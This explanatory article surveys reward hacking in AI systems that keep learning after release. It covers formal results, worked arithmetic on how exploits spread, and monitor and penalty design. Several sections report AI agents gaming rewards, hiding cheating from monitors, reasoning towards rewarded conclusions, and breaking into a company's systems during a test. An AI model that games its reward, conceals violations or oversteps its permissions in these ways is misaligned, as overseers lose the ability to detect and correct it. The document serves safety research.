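# Continual learning after deployment and the hacking of static rewards

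## How deployed systems keep learning, and what a static reward is

Reward hacking occurs when a learning system earns a high score through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the score. It appears in ordinary training, before release, but it matters more when the system keeps learning afterwards, because the search for a higher score then has no fixed end.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known early case in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon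 where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit each one as it reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical *reward*. The system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation is its *policy*, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses it for breaking the mug.

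The robot's owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. This is the *intended goal*, and it exists whether or not anything measures it. No instrument measures it directly, so a designer has to pick something measurable to stand in for it, a *proxy reward*, such as the amount of visible clutter. A robot that minimises visible clutter may well push things under the table. *Reward hacking* is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal, and an *exploit* is one particular behaviour of this kind, like the circling in the lagoon.

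An exploit looks like success on the proxy, so spotting it takes a second measurement. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives an example from two sets of reasoning problems that contained loopholes. Accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, while accuracy on separate test problems stagnated or fluctuated. Deployed systems often have no such test set.

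*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when it is strongly optimised. The problem persists in more capable models. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and they conclude that modern models' abilities can make the old failures worse.

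In 2016, Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course, or people could rate its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer from them a "common sense" reward that values finishing races. They warned that this last approach could mislead the agent. If leaving the road had only a small penalty in the training games, the agent might assume the same in a setting where the penalty is large.

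### Frozen systems and systems that learn in use

Most reinforcement learning has followed a pattern that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call "train-then-fix" in *Position*. Engineers train a policy, freeze it, deploy it, and retrain it when its performance drops too far. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and was fixed by the time it competed. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, followed the same pattern.

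The standard picture of a large language model is similar. Its developer trains it, fixes its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and releases it, and nothing one user types affects what another user sees. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote first given at the CoLLAS conference in 2025, warned that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model and do not suit one that keeps changing.

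*Continual learning* is any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from its experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a system as having an internal state *z*. The system's answer to an input *x* is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on both *z* and *x*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same input has the same distribution of possible answers on any day and for any user. In a system that learns, *z* changes with experience. It can change at three levels, which differ in where the change is stored and how long it lasts.

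The shortest-lived changes happen in the context window, the text a language model can use during one session. Someone who corrects ChatGPT early in a conversation will get different answers later on. A new session starts without the correction, unless the product has another form of memory.

Many products now keep learning through an external store, where the system writes information and reads it back in later sessions without changing its weights. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which the model mostly added to when a user told it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process introduced a year later goes through past chats and composes memories without being asked. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a much stronger version of that process on 4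 June 2026.

Anthropic offers something similar for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as ordinary files that developers can export and manage. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and successful routines, then reorganises the memory accordingly. The process can combine lessons from several agents, so what one agent learns may change how another behaves.

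Learning can also change the model's weights. The clearest current product example is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into reward and ships updated weights as often as every five hours. Placing Composer at this level takes some judgement, because Pacchiardi and colleagues focus mainly on systems that adapt continuously and on their own, not on new versions released by a provider, and Cursor tests each update before release. But training on users' responses and shipping the results, which can happen several times a day, is closer to continual learning than to an annual product launch.

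In late 2026 the first two levels are in wide use and the third is still rare. OpenAI describes applying memory to hundreds of millions of users. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe modifying weights after release as an area of active research. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, still presents a model that adjusts its own weights as a possible turning point. The experiment in the November paper was modest, and involved the model repairing a version of itself that the researchers had broken.

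### Rewards without weight changes

Few systems' weights change after release, but reward hacking can also occur in the others, because a reward can steer behaviour through context and memory too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains the mechanism, in which a model receives feedback during use from the user, its environment or another model that grades its work, and adapts its next attempt to that feedback.

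*COBALT* (2026) examined this in programming tasks. A model wrote code, saw the results of some tests and revised the code, but the researchers had made some of the tests wrong. The model could edit its program but not the tests. Even recent models often changed their programs to fit the faulty feedback, with no change to their weights.

Memory lets such behaviour persist across sessions. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes how an agent can extract rules of thumb that were associated with task success or user satisfaction in past interactions, then reuse them as shortcuts where they no longer serve the people concerned. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested a simple version of this in Wordle, a word-guessing game, by planting a loophole that gave access to the hidden solution. Three models each played 20 runs of ten games, with memory carried from game to game. They often took several games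 to find the loophole, but once a model had used it, it almost certainly used it again. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, since a model can't repeat an exploit before finding it. Still, the result shows how easily a single discovery can become a habit. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, did not hack in this set-up.

### Why a released system might need to learn

Whether systems should learn after release at all is disputed, since freezing them seems to avoid these risks. The case for learning is that the world keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change that a system meets after deployment, when it is in real use.

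A deployed system causes some of the changes it later has to deal with. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like, and a program that assigns drivers to passengers, like the one at the ride-hailing company Lyft, changes where the drivers will be for the next request.

Other changes would happen anyway, as demand varies with the seasons, markets shift and machines wear out. Behdin and colleagues simulated this kind of change with a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy trained once and then frozen failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. The simulation was simple, and its goal stayed perfectly clear throughout, unlike those of most deployed systems.

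Goals also change. A company's priorities shift, a regulator issues new rules, or a developer tightens a safety constraint, and behaviour that was right last year is now wrong even though the environment is the same. People impose these changes from outside. Behdin and colleagues treat them as changes in the reward function, following the common assumption in reinforcement learning that a reward can express any goal. In practice, somebody has to notice that the goal has changed and rewrite the reward function.

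The last source is novelty. Any finite period of training leaves out situations that will come up later, and some of those will be rare and very harmful. Behdin and colleagues support this with the "big world hypothesis", that the world is always more complex than any agent in it can represent.

Not every system benefits from continual learning. Checkers is a solved game, so a program that already plays it perfectly gains nothing from further learning. For harder cases, Behdin and colleagues use a definition from David Abel and colleagues, who call a problem one of continual reinforcement learning "if the best agents never stop learning". Whether a system keeps learning can depend on a single setting, the size of each adjustment to its policy. Many training procedures shrink the adjustments towards zero, so the policy eventually settles. If they never shrink to zero, the search continues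 indefinitely, which is useful in a changing world but also leaves unlimited time to find ways to exploit a static reward.

The argument requires that some usable reward still arrive after release, a condition Behdin and colleagues call *measurable deployment*. In the factory, a robot vacuum cleaner is surrounded by instruments that measure its work, while in a home the feedback is sporadic at best. Without a reward, a system has nothing to learn from, and they limit their claim to cases where the signal exists and can be trusted. They give click-through rates, revenue and the rate at which users accept suggestions as examples of reliable feedback.

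The reliability condition ensures a steady supply of proxy reward, but the proxy may still be a poor one. A click counter, for example, may count every click accurately and still give little indication of whether the click did the user any good.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that language models in real use rarely receive a numerical score. They usually receive text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, and the paper considers it impractical to build a reward function for every new setting. Its proposed method therefore learns directly from the text. Developers who want a numerical reward usually have to derive it from something users happen to do, such as clicking "accept".

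### Live feedback and adaptive rewards

A *static reward* is one whose scoring rule does not change as the system learns. A reward based on clicks that users made a few minutes ago can still be static. Suppose a coding assistant earns +1 for every edit that a user accepts. The clicks are new each day, but the rule that turns a click into a number is the same as it was at launch. If the assistant learns to propose trivial edits that users accept without reading, each of them still earns +1.

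A worked example comes from Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next action. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

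which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25 percent. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore speak up when it estimates at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance and otherwise stay silent. The reward in the actual product is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion, for instance.

Cursor takes between an hour and a half and two hours to release a new version and collect data on it, so the feedback is recent. But the reward values, 0.75 and −0.25, reflect a designer's judgement about how many unwanted interruptions one useful suggestion is worth. The model learns from users' clicks how to act on that judgement, which the clicks cannot change.

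The same test applies to more elaborate scoring methods. A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs, usually from human judgements. It is a static reward if nobody retrains it while the policy changes. A fixed *rubric*, a written list of criteria for marking an answer, is also a static reward. Anthropic's managed agents can work towards a rubric that the developer writes. A separate grader checks each attempt against the criteria and points out what is missing, and the agent tries again. The rubric is static because its criteria stay the same, even though the grader's comments differ each time.

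A reward is adaptive when the rule itself changes, for example when engineers add a criterion or retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. It is a *co-evolving reward* if they make these changes during training, in response to what the policy has learned to do.

Human feedback makes a reward with a fixed formula slightly less static, because people adapt. Programmers who find that accepted edits keep breaking their code may accept fewer of them, which lowers the reward. This corrects only failures that users notice and can trace to an edit they accepted.

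### Exploited rewards and outdated rewards

A static reward can fail in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both end with a high score and a poor result. In the first, the policy changes as the system learns to exploit a gap that existed from the start between the proxy and the intended goal. In the second, the world or the goal changes, and a reward that used to be adequate becomes outdated.

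CoastRunners is a pure case of exploitation, because the targets, the points and the purpose of the race stayed the same throughout training and only the policy changed. Learning can also go wrong when a system has found no loophole. Behdin and colleagues mention that a degrading sensor may report misleading observations and so corrupt the learning signal. A change in the law can do similar damage if the old scoring rule keeps rewarding conduct that is no longer allowed.

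In principle, an engineer could tell an outdated reward from an exploited one by holding either the policy or the environment fixed. If the score drifts away from the goal while the policy is frozen, the reward has gone out of date. If the score diverges from the goal while the policy learns in an unchanging environment, the policy has found an exploit. The distinction matters because regular recalibration would deal with the sensor but would not have helped with the CoastRunners boat, where the score was working correctly.

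The test is seldom this clean in deployed systems, because their own actions help change the world. When the recommender launched, counting clicks may have been a fair guide to its users' interests. After a year of suggestions, the same count measures tastes that the system has helped to form. If the policy has learned to cultivate tastes that are easy to satisfy, it has both exploited the rule and made it out of date. The operator's dashboard shows a rising click rate whether or not this has happened.

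## Formal results on why longer learning finds the flaws in a static reward

Designers would like to know in advance whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. They compare the proxy with a *true reward*, a scoring rule that would express the intended goal perfectly if anyone could write it down. The two are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

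*proxy*(π) < *proxy*(π′) and *true*(π) > *true*(π′),

where *proxy*(π) and *true*(π) are the total rewards that policy π can expect under each rule. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A proxy is *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that gives the robot a point only for cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't earn more points by choosing an option that leaves fewer rooms clean.

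This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If robots can also act at random, one might clean only the kitchen every day, while another cleans only the attic, on half of all days. The proxy gives the second robot an average of half a point a day and the first none, even though the first cleans a whole room a day and the second averages half a room. Allowing random behavior therefore makes the proxy hackable, even though its rule hasn't changed.

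Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. When policies can assign any probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score, in which case the system can't learn anything from it.

A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the reward function supplying the weights. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and a policy that moves in that direction earns more reward. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some movements increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. A policy whose action probabilities can be adjusted freely can make small movements in every direction, including these.

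The theorem still holds when we consider only the policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed margin of the maximum, however small the margin. So it doesn't help to ignore bad policies on the grounds that training will soon leave them behind. The theorem also holds for nearly deterministic policies, because they too can shift a little in every direction.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as the eight ways of choosing which of three rooms to clean. Every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But a designer who writes down a plausible reward cannot be sure it is such a proxy. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than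 cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3).

The theorem's discouraging result concerns policies like those of language models, which draw each word from a probability distribution that training adjusts in small steps. The match is inexact, because Skalse and colleagues considered only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current situation and action.

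The theorem does not show how likely hacking is. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Some such pairs are harmless in practice. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes would score poorly if it solved climate change instead, even though human welfare would improve greatly, but nobody expects it to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. The theorem also does not involve time, so it shows that almost any static proxy has a flaw but not how long a learning system takes to reach it.

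### Why a longer list of criteria does not close the gap

Designers often respond to a flawed proxy by scoring more things. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, credits Gupta and colleagues with showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions. A short proof establishes an extreme version of this limit, which is that for any finite list of yes-or-no criteria, some goal is uncorrelated with the resulting score.

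Suppose a rubric for medical answers has three criteria: whether the answer cites a source, whether it suggests seeing a doctor and whether it stays under 300 words. These criteria sort all possible answers into at most eight groups, and every answer in a group gets the same score. A goal can vary within the groups but have the same average in each. Accuracy would be such a goal if accurate answers were equally common in every group, and the score would then give no information about accuracy, however one weights the criteria. Twenty criteria allow about a million groups, but most questions have far more possible answers, so such goals still exist.

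This worst-case result rules out only a universal rubric, one that would work for any goal. The proof uses a goal constructed to defeat the list of criteria, which may be a goal that nobody has. Doctors who write a rubric know a good deal about medical answers, so their criteria will normally correlate with quality.

The more practical worry is that the correlation between rubric scores and quality depends on which answers the system gives. At launch, answers that cite sources may also be more accurate, because careful answers tend to do both. Once training rewards citations, the model may learn to add them to careless answers too, which weakens the correlation even though the rubric hasn't changed. A rubric that tracked quality well in testing may therefore no longer do so after a month of learning.

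### Discovery

Some simple arithmetic shows how time comes in. Suppose that a system stumbles on a particular exploit with probability *p* in each interaction. The chance that it has done so at least once in *n* interactions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately 1 − e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

An exploit that occurs once per million interactions on average has a 63 percent chance of appearing within the first million and a 99.3 percent chance within the first five million. A test of 10,000 interactions before release would have a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

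Most rewards have more than one flaw, and the chances of finding each one add up. A learner is as likely to find one of a thousand exploits that each have a probability of one in a billion as it is to find a single exploit with a probability of one in a million. If engineers remove the more common exploit, the thousand rare ones remain.

The calculation assumes that interactions are independent and that *p* stays the same. But the policy changes as it learns, and *p* can change with it. *p* may fall if the policy settles into a narrow routine and stops trying actions that would lead to an exploit, or rise if the policy learns skills that let it carry out exploits it couldn't at launch. If *p* stays at exactly zero, the policy will never find an exploit.

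A frozen system would also stumble on the exploit about once per million interactions, and that rate would stay the same for as long as people used it. In a system that learns from its reward, the reward reinforces the accidental exploit and makes the system more likely to repeat it.

### Growth

Under one simple learning rule, each update multiplies the share of interactions in which the system uses each behaviour by e raised to the power of that behaviour's reward, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If the only two behaviours are an exploit worth 1.0 and honest work worth 0.7, each update multiplies the ratio of exploit to honest work by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

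If the exploit starts with a share of 0.1 percent, the ratio starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 1 after ln(999) / 0.3 = 23.02 updates, so the exploit's share passes half at the 24th update. This takes five days at one update every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor reports for its Composer model. The table also assumes that the exploit is worth nothing to users and that honest work is worth its full 0.7.

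| Updates | Days | Share of exploit | Average reward | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.0% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 28.8% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 57.3% | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 89.0% | 0.97 | 0.08 |

For the first two days, almost nothing seems to happen. Then the average reward climbs steeply while the value to users collapses, so the reward alone would look like good news. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer only doubles the time it takes to pass a share of one half. An exploit that starts at one in a million gets there after 47 updates, or about ten days.

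The five-day estimate generously assumes that the rewards are constant, that the system measures them without error, and that the size of each adjustment is fixed at a convenient value. If each update were a tenth as strong, the exploit would take 231 updates, or about seven weeks.

The learning rule matters even more. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models reinforcement learning with the replicator equation, which describes natural selection and is the continuous version of the rule above. Hochberg notes that rare behaviours spread more slowly under policy gradient, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning of language models. This is because a policy-gradient update learns from a behaviour roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. With the simplest version of the method and a step size of one, the exploit in the example would need about 1,700 updates to pass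 half, or almost a year at one update every five hours. The exploit becomes dominant under both rules, but the example can't be used to forecast when.

### Penalties and limits on drift

Suppose a monitor catches the exploit with probability *d* and subtracts a penalty *P* each time, so the exploit's expected reward falls to 1 − *dP*. If the penalty only takes back the reward (*P* = 1) and the monitor catches one exploit in five, the exploit is still worth 0.8, compared with 0.7 for honest work. The exploit's share then passes half after 70 updates instead of 24, a delay of about ten days. The share shrinks only if *dP* exceeds 0.3, and it then keeps shrinking for as long as the monitor works equally well.

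Limiting drift doesn't require detecting anything. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original. The best policy under this penalty gives each behaviour its original share times e^(reward/β), rescaled as before. In the example, this is exactly the mixture that the unrestrained system passes through after 1/β updates. The exploit's share therefore stops growing at 2 percent with β = 0.1, the table's figure for ten updates, and at 28.8 percent with β = 0.05.

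Like stopping early, a limit on drift holds back useful learning along with the exploit. For a system that keeps learning after release, the limit stays fixed indefinitely if developers measure drift from the original model, but it moves with each release if they measure from the latest one. In the second case, with β = 0.1 and training that reaches its optimum each time, the exploit rises from 0.1 percent to 2 percent in the first release and to 89 percent by the third.

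Some evidence suggests that strong limits on drift work in practice. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which language models earned reward for passing a visible coding test, while researchers kept other tests hidden. A large gap between the two pass rates suggests that a model learned to satisfy the visible test without solving the problem. The runs also used probes, which are detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. For two of the three datasets used to build the probes, every run with the strongest limit on drift had a gap of less than ten percentage points. A small gap can also mean that a model failed both kinds of test, so this result doesn't prove that the models became useful.

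### Measuring what training selects for

The worked example has only two behaviours with known rewards, but in a real training run many behaviours change at once, and researchers often disagree about which ones the reward is favouring. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for settling such disagreements by measurement. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team reports verifying it empirically across training pipelines and models. If developers can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, they can change its cause and not just punish the trait when it appears.

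The two-behaviour example contains a single pressure, which is easy to write down. If *y* is the exploit's share, *u* its reward and *ū* the average reward, then in a small update the share changes in proportion to

*y*(*u* − *ū*).

This product is the covariance between using the exploit and earning reward, a measure of how much the two vary together. It explains the slow start in the table, because a behaviour with a tiny share has a tiny covariance with reward, however much reward it earns.

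Measuring this covariance for each behaviour of interest may not be enough to forecast a training run, because behaviours in a neural network share the same weights, so a change to one can alter another. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives the early effect of training from both the covariance with reward and the network's sensitivity to change in different directions. One direction was 10 to 100 times more sensitive than most of the others. This helps explain why answers grew longer even though longer answers to the same prompt tended to earn less reward. Covariance alone would have predicted shorter answers. The analysis covers answer length early in training, but an exploit could in principle spread in the same way, as a side effect of changes that the reward favours for other reasons.

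How widely a behaviour applies may also matter. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a system can reason about how to get reward instead of just doing things that happen to earn it. In the model, such reasoning can start with a very small probability and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be. This is plausibly because a trick specific to one task earns reward only on that task, while reasoning about the scoring can earn reward on all of them. Users bring a system very varied tasks, so this would be a concern for learning after release, but so far it is a hypothesis supported by a toy model.

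### When breaking a rule pays

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models behind the agents appeared to understand their safety instructions. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that such behaviour results from training that focuses on reward. Baum studies an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Reward optimization favours breaking the rule when doing so brings more expected reward, after penalties, than following it.

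One simple way to write this condition uses *M* for the mission's reward, *s*₁ for the chance of success when the agent breaks the rule and *s*₀ for the chance when it complies. With *d* and *P* as before, breaking the rule pays when

(*s*₁ − *s*₀)*M* > *dP*.

The left side is what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and the right side is its expected penalty. Suppose a mission worth 1 always succeeds if the agent breaks the rule and succeeds 70 percent of the time if it doesn't. The gain is 0.3. With a penalty of 5 and a monitor that catches 10 percent of violations, the expected penalty is 0.5, so training favours compliance.

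Now suppose the agent finds another way of breaking the rule, which the monitor catches only 4 percent of the time. The expected penalty falls to 0.2, so this violation earns 0.8, more than the 0.7 for compliance, although the reward, the penalty and the monitor are unchanged. Under the growth rule above, the hidden violations spread, while the obvious ones die out because they earn only 0.5. More training can thus reduce safety when the monitor is adequate for the agent's first violations but not for those it learns later.

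Baum concludes that an agent under this kind of training may learn to treat a safety rule as an obstacle to get round, rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote it intended. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because if the agent can tell that training apart from its training on tasks, it can learn to follow the rules in one setting and ignore them in the other.

Baum extends the analysis to *motivated reasoning*, in which a system reasons towards a conclusion that earns reward, and argues that reward can favour it even when nobody scores the reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this account. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning and had a second model rate their reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). On every task, the models used more motivated reasoning as training went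 on, to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles. Because the rater was also a language model, it may have missed the subtler cases.

### Larger penalties and better monitors

In Baum's condition, a large enough penalty makes up for a weak monitor. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out when this is true. Economists have long held that a severe penalty lets inspections be rare. For people, the penalty is limited because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, but the developer of an AI system sets the scale of its penalties and faces no such limit. In their model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

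If an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty can deter every type of agent, because even a huge penalty has an expected value of zero when there is no chance of detection. Stronger auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to catch, since agents that still break the rules work harder to hide it.

Gans and Holden think that one failure in the Hugging Face incident was that the penalty was too small. Most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by an OpenAI model. An agent that gave up on such a task earned nothing, and the worst punishment the agents expected for cheating was disqualification, which would also leave them with nothing. A forbidden attempt was therefore never worse than stopping. In terms of the inequality, *s*₀ is zero and *P* is no larger than *M*, so an attempt that would succeed if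 undetected is worthwhile unless detection is certain.

Their optimism about large penalties depends on the agent already knowing the odds it faces. A system in training has to learn those odds from experience, and some training methods remove much of the effect of a penalty's size. GRPO, a widely used method, has a model attempt the same task several times and rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to a common spread. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth incurs a penalty, the eighth scores −√7, or about −2.65, after rescaling and the others score about +0.38, whether the penalty was 5 or 5,000.

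*TAP* (2026) tested this with agents that could check before acting or act directly. Acting directly was usually fine but sometimes caused a violation. Even with the negative rewards multiplied by four or eight, the agents rarely checked first, and most episodes in the risky setting ended in a violation. Groups of attempts in which nothing went wrong contained no penalty, and training on them continued to favour acting without a check. Very rare audits would presumably have the same problem, since most groups would contain no audit.

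Hochberg's model deals with concealment more directly. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. If detection forfeits the reward, concealed cheating beats open cheating when

*d*_open − *d*_hidden > *c*,

where the two *d*s are the chances of detection and *c* is the cost of concealment, measured in the same units as a reward of 1. Suppose that a monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of the concealed kind, while cheating and concealment each cost 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.60. On a task that the agent believes to be impossible, honest work earns nothing, so concealed cheating takes over. The monitor's alarms fall by two thirds although the agent is cheating just as often. On tasks that the agent is confident of solving, the penalty can do what it should and bring back honest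 work.

A penalty on top of the lost reward increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. It can still make both unprofitable if it is large enough and the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. In one of Hochberg's examples, the penalty has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's alarms, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

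Experiments suggest that this can happen, though not that it always does. Hochberg cites a study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, the first model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to. Penalties did better in the 266 coding runs. Scores on the visible tests and the full set differed by more than 30 percentage points in 72 percent of runs without a penalty, but in only 14 percent of those with the largest one. Hochberg accepts that these runs don't show penalties increasing concealment. The results are compatible with the formal model, in which a penalty can either remove cheating or hide it, depending on the odds of detection and the difficulty of the tasks.

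An alternative is to let the model learn from detected exploits without penalizing them. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor useful early in training may later fail to detect hacking if its judgments feed into the reward. Their method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent hacks that the monitors had missed. Deleting parameters after training is easier to apply to a model that finishes training before release than to one that never stops training.

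Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the faulty test that made it possible. Concealment then has a drawback and no benefit, so nothing in training favours it. But this means changing the scoring rule, and developers can only repair flaws they know about. Hochberg warns that repairs may therefore also favour cheating that the monitors can't see.

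## Arguments over letting the reward change too

When engineers repair a reward only after finding an exploit, the system has already used it. A more ambitious idea is for the reward function to keep learning from users while the policy learns from the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, described an early form in which a system learns a reward function by interacting with its user and then optimises it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a version for agents that keep learning for months or years and take most of their reward from measurements of the world.

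### A reward that users can correct

Language models usually earn reward when a person approves of an answer, before anyone has seen the result of acting on it. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue. A health assistant, for example, learns to give advice that an expert finds sensible, whether or not the advice makes anyone healthier.

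"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes using *grounded rewards*, which are signals that come from the environment, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good. An expert's approval of the recipe on paper is not grounded, because the expert is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

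Any single signal of this kind would be a static proxy, and Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing one does not seem like a way to build an AI that people can steer. They propose having a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

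Two optimisations then run at once. At the lower level, the agent looks for behaviour that scores well under the current reward. At the upper level, the system looks for a reward whose pursuit leaves the user satisfied. Silver and Sutton give no formula, but in a very simple version the reward would be a weighted sum,

*r* = *w*₁ × heart rate score + *w*₂ × sleep score + *w*₃ × steps score,

and user satisfaction would determine the weights.

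Suppose the weights start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent has two plans to choose from.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late in the evening | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Shorter walks and earlier nights | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The agent recommends the late walks. After two weeks the user is exhausted and says so, and the system changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The second plan now scores higher, so the agent switches to it. The user never had to explain what was wrong with the reward or know that it was a weighted sum.

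Adjusting the reward in response to user ratings has two advantages. First, a few ratings can guide a lot of learning, because the agent gets thousands of measurements for each rating it requests. Second, the reward doesn't have to be right at the start. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any fixed proxy has a flaw, but an adaptive reward can still work despite a flaw if people notice the effects and correct them in time. In the example where an exploit took over in five days, users were already much worse off by the fourth day, so a satisfaction rating might have revealed the problem while the reward was still rising.

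Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. With an adaptive reward, they argue, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal long before it got that far. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They also say that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

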